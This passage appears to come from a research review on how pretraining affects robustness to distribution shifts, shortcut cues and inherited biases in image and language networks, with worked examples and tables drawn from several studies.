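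## Natural distribution shifts and misleading cues

Most of the tests so far used puzzles, artificial pictures or invented sentences. Comparisons on ordinary photographs and text are harder to interpret, because pretrained models are usually more accurate in distribution. A model that is more accurate in distribution tends to be more accurate under a shift too, so a higher score under a shift doesn't prove that a pretrained model is less brittle.

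### Allowing for ordinary accuracy

*Effective robustness*, a measure that Taori and colleagues introduced in 2020, corrects for this. It uses a regularity among models trained from scratch. If researchers plot each model's accuracy under a shift against its in-distribution accuracy, the points often lie close to a straight line. The line fits best after they convert both accuracies with the function Φ⁻¹, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Effective robustness is the distance above that line:

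effective robustness = accuracy under the shift − Φ(a × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + b),

where a and b come from the models trained from scratch.

Suppose a is 1 and b is −0.5. For a pretrained model with 80% in-distribution accuracy, Φ⁻¹(0.80) = 0.84, so the line predicts an accuracy of Φ(0.84 − 0.5) = Φ(0.34), or about 63%, under the shift. If the model scores 70%, its effective robustness is 7 points. For a second model with 90% in-distribution accuracy, the line predicts 78%. If that model scores 75%, its effective robustness is −3 points, even though it is more accurate than the first model under the shift.

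Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, fitted the line to 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet and compared them with 55 models that were pretrained and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. On sketches of the same kinds of object, some pretrained models were far above the line. On ImageNet-V2, new photographs collected to resemble the originals, none was more than 1.80 points above it, so pretrained models were about as brittle on that shift as equally accurate models trained from scratch. Size and data alone did not help, since the largest pretrained model had a billion weights and was pretrained on 2 billion captioned pictures.

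The result on sketches needs some caution, because sketches are common on the web and a pretraining set of billions of web pictures probably includes many of them. Sketches would then be new only to the models trained from scratch.

### New inputs and familiar biases

Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to unfamiliar inputs but doesn't correct for biases in the fine-tuning data. They begin with a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results.

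Suppose it tells cats from dogs using two numbers, one for ear shape and one for how dark the picture is. Every training photograph was taken by day, so darkness is always 0. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its input, so the weight for darkness never moves. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions,

final weights = weights set by the training data + the part of the starting weights that the data cannot change.

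Pretraining can affect the trained classifier's answers only through the second term. It changes them at night, but by day a pretrained classifier gives the same answers as one trained from scratch. Now suppose 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. The setting does vary in training, so the data determine how much weight the classifier gives it, and the classifier will rely on it whatever its starting weights were.

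In a deep network, the starting weights can affect much more than this, so the proof doesn't carry over. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore tested the idea by altering ImageNet in four ways:

- Half of the training pictures had a colour tint that matched their class, and the rest had random tints. All the test pictures had random tints.
- Half of the classes were rare in training and common in the test.
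- The test pictures had random tints, but the training pictures had none.
- The test pictures were upside down.

Vision transformers with two kinds of pretraining had almost no effective robustness to the first two changes, which introduce nothing new, but had substantial effective robustness to the last two, which introduce something new. The baseline was weaker than in the main comparison because it came from one network at different points in training instead of many networks.

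Pretraining did help in one case, when 90% of the training pictures had the tint of their class. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that the few remaining pictures were almost a new kind of input, and that a pretrained network generalizes better from a handful of examples.

They also tried to separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures in existing test sets by training a classifier to tell ImageNet pictures from those in each set. They counted a test picture as familiar if it could plausibly have come from ImageNet. Pretraining helped much more with the unfamiliar pictures, both among sketches and in a set of paintings, cartoons and sculptures. This remained true when they compared pictures of similar difficulty.

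But only 162 of about 50,900 sketches counted as familiar. The classifier also marked 8,080 of ImageNet-V2's 10,000 photographs as unfamiliar, but pretraining barely helped with those either. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that these photographs may be harder rather than truly different. If so, pretraining doesn't necessarily help with pictures that a classifier can tell apart from the training data.

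### Fine-tuning on 64 faces

If pretraining helps a model handle unfamiliar inputs and the bias comes from the fine-tuning data, fine-tuning on a small unbiased dataset might work better than on a large biased one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with the task of identifying whether a person's hair was blond. In the photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a network can use gender as a clue. They measured each model's accuracy on its worst group among blond women, non-blond women, blond men and non-blond men.

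A CLIP network fine-tuned on the full collection did little better on its worst group than the trend among networks trained from scratch would predict. The researchers then edited photographs of 32 women to make a copy of each with the opposite hair colour. Fine-tuning the same pretrained network on just these 64 pictures made it accurate and much more robust.

Networks trained from scratch on edited pictures were also robust for their level of accuracy, but they were much less accurate, even when trained on many more pictures. The pretrained network was better at applying what it had learned from women to men, who did not appear in the small dataset. A simpler dataset of unedited pictures, with equal numbers of blond and non-blond women, also helped, but less.

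Pretraining and a correction for bias can also work together. Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined pretraining with retraining the last layer on data that gave each region equal weight, and tested this on satellite images from different years and regions. The two methods mostly fixed different mistakes, and the combination fixed most of both sets.

Changing the training objective may matter more than pretraining. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) studies generative classifiers, which learn what the pictures in each class look like and then choose the class that best accounts for a new picture. On CelebA, a ResNet-50 pretrained on 1.2 million labelled photographs had less effective robustness than a generative classifier trained from scratch. This comparison was preliminary, but Ahuja and colleagues also found that the training objective mattered in language networks.

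### When a cue is almost always right

A more recent study found that pretraining can protect networks from misleading cues, at least when exceptions are rare. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, added three kinds of cue to image tasks:

- A handwritten digit in the corner of a picture matched the object's class.
- A land or water background matched the type of bird.
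- A person's gender matched their hair colour.

In the strongest version, they made the cue match in 127 of every 128 training pictures. They then tested the networks on pictures where the cue carried no information. The networks started either from random weights or from pretraining on ImageNet labels. The table gives error rates, so lower is better:

| Cue and network | Fine-tuned, no cue in training | Fine-tuned, cue in training | From scratch, no cue in training | From scratch, cue in training |
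|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint digit, VGG-11 | 6.9% | 29.2% | 6.7% | 46.1% |
| Faint digit, ResNet-18 | 4.1% | 11.3% | 6.7% | 35.1% |
| Background, VGG-11 | 2.5% | 25.3% | 4.9% | 35.2% |
| Background, ResNet-18 | 2.1% | 18.2% | 7.1% | 36.7% |
| Gender, VGG-11 | 6.0% | 21.3% | 6.3% | 20.5% |
| Gender, ResNet-18 | 5.9% | 19.4% | 6.3% | 21.4% |

The first row is the fairest comparison, because the two VGG-11 networks were about equally accurate when trained without a misleading cue. The cue added 22 points to the fine-tuned network's error and 39 points to the error of the network trained from scratch. Pretraining also helped with backgrounds but made almost no difference with gender.

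These are raw error rates, not effective robustness, so part of the gap in the other rows may reflect better features overall. Still, they show that pretraining on labelled photographs doesn't make image networks more brittle in general, even though the same kind of pretraining made networks worse at held-out attribute combinations.

A cue that matches in 127 of 128 pictures leaves very few exceptions, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues also found that pretraining helps when exceptions are rare. The results therefore may not conflict with the claim that pretraining can't remove a bias in the data, although they seem to. Tsoy and Konstantinov also tested a weaker version, in which the cue matched in 15 of 16 pictures. There, the faint digit added 10 points to the error of the fine-tuned VGG-11 and 18 points to the error of the one trained from scratch. The gender result agrees with the earlier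 finding on CelebA that pretraining helped little.

### Where the network stores the cue

Tsoy and Konstantinov also measured which layers pick up the cue. They divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained two versions side by side, one on clean pictures and one on pictures with the cue. Some blocks could learn from clean pictures while the others learned from pictures with the cue, and all of them adapted to one another during training. For the early blocks, they calculated

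share of the cue's harm = (error with all blocks trained on the cue − error with the early blocks trained on clean pictures) ÷ total error added by the cue.

If the cue raises the error from 5% to 25%, and training the early blocks on clean pictures lowers it to 10%, those blocks account for 15 of the 20 added percentage points, or 75% of the harm.

Pretraining shifted the harm to later blocks in a small vision transformer but to earlier blocks in VGG-11. With a strongly visible digit, the transformer's first block accounted for 24% of the harm when the network was trained from scratch, but only 1% when it was fine-tuned from pretrained weights. The next two blocks of the fine-tuned transformer accounted for about 80%. In VGG-11, the fourth block accounted for 72% of the harm with pretraining, while the fourth and fifth accounted for 32% and 52% without it.

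No single block accounted for all the harm in either kind of network. In the fine-tuned transformer, the six blocks' shares of the harm, measured one block at a time, added up to about 150%, because changing one block altered what the others did. These results don't show which starting point made the networks more modular, since a module can span several layers and one layer can contain parts of several modules.

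The last layer was the easiest to correct. Training it on clean pictures, while all the earlier blocks trained on the cue, removed between 74% and 81% of the errors added by the strongly visible digit, with or without pretraining. The earlier blocks still held most of the information about the real objects, but the original last layer wasn't using it. Similarly, the general rule remained alongside the shortcut in Kawata and colleagues' copying task.

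### Biases from pretraining

Starting weights that survive fine-tuning can also do harm. If the cat-and-dog classifier learned in pretraining to associate darkness with dogs, fine-tuning on daytime photographs will leave the weight on darkness unchanged. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) uses the same argument to explain how a pretrained network can pass its biases on to a new task.

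They first planted a bias by adding a small yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures. After pretraining on these, they fine-tuned networks on other collections that contained no such squares and measured

success rate = correctly classified pictures that the square makes wrong ÷ all correctly classified pictures.

The rate is the share of a network's correct answers that the square makes wrong, so if it makes 18 of 90 correct answers wrong, the rate is 20%. Networks with the planted bias were more sensitive to the square, even when only a few ImageNet pictures had contained it. In most of the architectures tested, the effect was weaker when fine-tuning changed all the layers than when it changed only the last one.

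Adding squares at random to the new training pictures removed the bias if every layer could change, but not if the earlier layers stayed frozen. This is a disadvantage of keeping pretrained features fixed, because the last layer may not be able to get rid of a harmful one.

Ordinary ImageNet pretraining passed on biases too. Salman and colleagues pasted either a yellow circle resembling a tennis ball or a chain-link pattern over pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. ImageNet has classes for tennis balls and chain-link fences, but CIFAR-10 does not. On the altered pictures, fine-tuned networks favoured particular classes, while the answers of networks trained from scratch stayed spread almost evenly across the classes.

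This is direct evidence that pretraining can create a weakness that training from scratch doesn't. How much it matters in practice is less clear, because the patterns were pasted on deliberately, and for these two cues Salman and colleagues report how the answers shifted but not how much accuracy the networks lost. Cohen-Wang and colleagues accept that pretraining would hurt extrapolation in this case if tennis balls started to appear in the pictures.

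Biases inherited from pretraining can often be corrected. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, found that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning dataset could remove them, often with little effect on performance. Pretraining may also make a network less likely to learn a new bias. In *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025), fine-tuned transformers relied slightly less on an object's position than those trained from scratch. One suggested reason is that a pretrained network already processes position in a particular way, which would have to change before the network could use the new pattern.

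### How fine-tuning can spoil good features

Even good pretrained features can get worse during fine-tuning. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared training all the layers of a pretrained network, training only the last layer, and doing one after the other. The table shows average accuracy, over six tasks in distribution and ten shifts:

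| Layers trained | In distribution | Under a shift |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last first, then all | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning every layer gave 2 points higher accuracy in distribution than training only the last layer, but 7 points lower accuracy under a distribution shift. The loss under shift was largest when the new pictures looked very different from the training pictures. On paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects, a CLIP network scored 52.4% after full fine-tuning and 70.6% when only its last layer was trained. Full fine-tuning did better on CIFAR-10.1, which closely imitates CIFAR-10, scoring 92.3% compared with 82.7% for last-layer training.

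A small example shows how this happens. Suppose the correct answer is x₁ + x₂, and a network computes

v × (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂),

where pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to 1. These features are perfect, and the network only has to learn that v is 1. But v belongs to the new last layer and starts at 0, and x₂ is 0 in every training example.

Training only the last layer raises v to 1 and makes the network correct on every input. Training all the weights raises v and b₁ together until their product is 1, but leaves b₂ unchanged. With very small steps, v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of −1, so training ends with v at about 0.79 and b₁ at about 1.27. The network still fits the training data perfectly, but for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it outputs 0.79 instead of 1, because its last layer has adjusted to a feature that changed only for inputs like the training data.

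Training the last layer first avoids this, because v is already 1 by the time the other weights can change, which leaves no error to correct. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues prove the same result for larger two-layer linear networks with perfect pretrained features.

Measurements on a ResNet-50 offer some support. Full fine-tuning moved its features by an average of 0.0188 for familiar kinds of animal and 0.0167 for new ones, a small difference in the predicted direction. Training the last layer first reduced both movements to about 0.001, which is stronger evidence that this method protects the features. Stopping training early did not solve the problem, even when the researchers used the shifted test pictures to choose the stopping point.

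These results also bear on the disagreement between Camposampiero and colleagues, who fine-tuned their networks, and Uselis and colleagues, who froze theirs. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues compared both methods on the same pretrained networks and found that fine-tuning can cause brittleness, though they tested different shifts from the other two groups. Both methods still did better than training from scratch, so fine-tuning had removed only some of the robustness that pretraining provided.

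Training the last layer first protects the pretrained features, but it doesn't help with every problem. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried it on pictures with class-specific tints, the networks relied on the tint as much as before, because the last layer had learned from the same biased pictures.

### One hundred copies of BERT

Two copies of one pretrained model can also learn different rules from the same data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Between runs, they changed only the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the new last layer.

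The copies had almost the same accuracy in distribution, between 83.6% and 84.8%. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where guessing would give 50%. The second sentence doesn't follow from the first, but a model that only checks whether the words match will predict that it does.

The average was only 19%, so most copies had learned something close to the word-matching shortcut. Pretraining on a large amount of text had not prevented this. But McCoy and colleagues did not train BERT from scratch on the task, so we can't tell whether pretraining made the shortcut more or less likely, or whether it increased the variation between copies.

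Many of the other comparisons used only three to five runs. With the standard deviation of 17 points on these pairs, an average of three runs would have a standard error of about 10 points, and the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 14. A large advantage for one start could easily arise by chance.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the copies that learned the shortcut and those that didn't had ended up in separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights. The same pretrained weights can lead to either region.

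Variation between runs depends on the model and the task. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The standard deviation of the error was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. After removing the variation due to which examples happened to be in the test set, the estimates were 0.21 and 2.08 points, so nearly all of the larger model's variation came from real differences in performance between runs.

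In some tasks, the effect of pretraining is much larger than the variation between repeated runs. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) tests networks that replace slow physics simulations. Across repeated fine-tuning runs, the error in predicted lift ranged from 0.0360 to 0.0394 on one target dataset and from 0.0436 to 0.0478 on another. Networks trained from scratch had larger errors than the pretrained ones, and the gap was much larger than either range.
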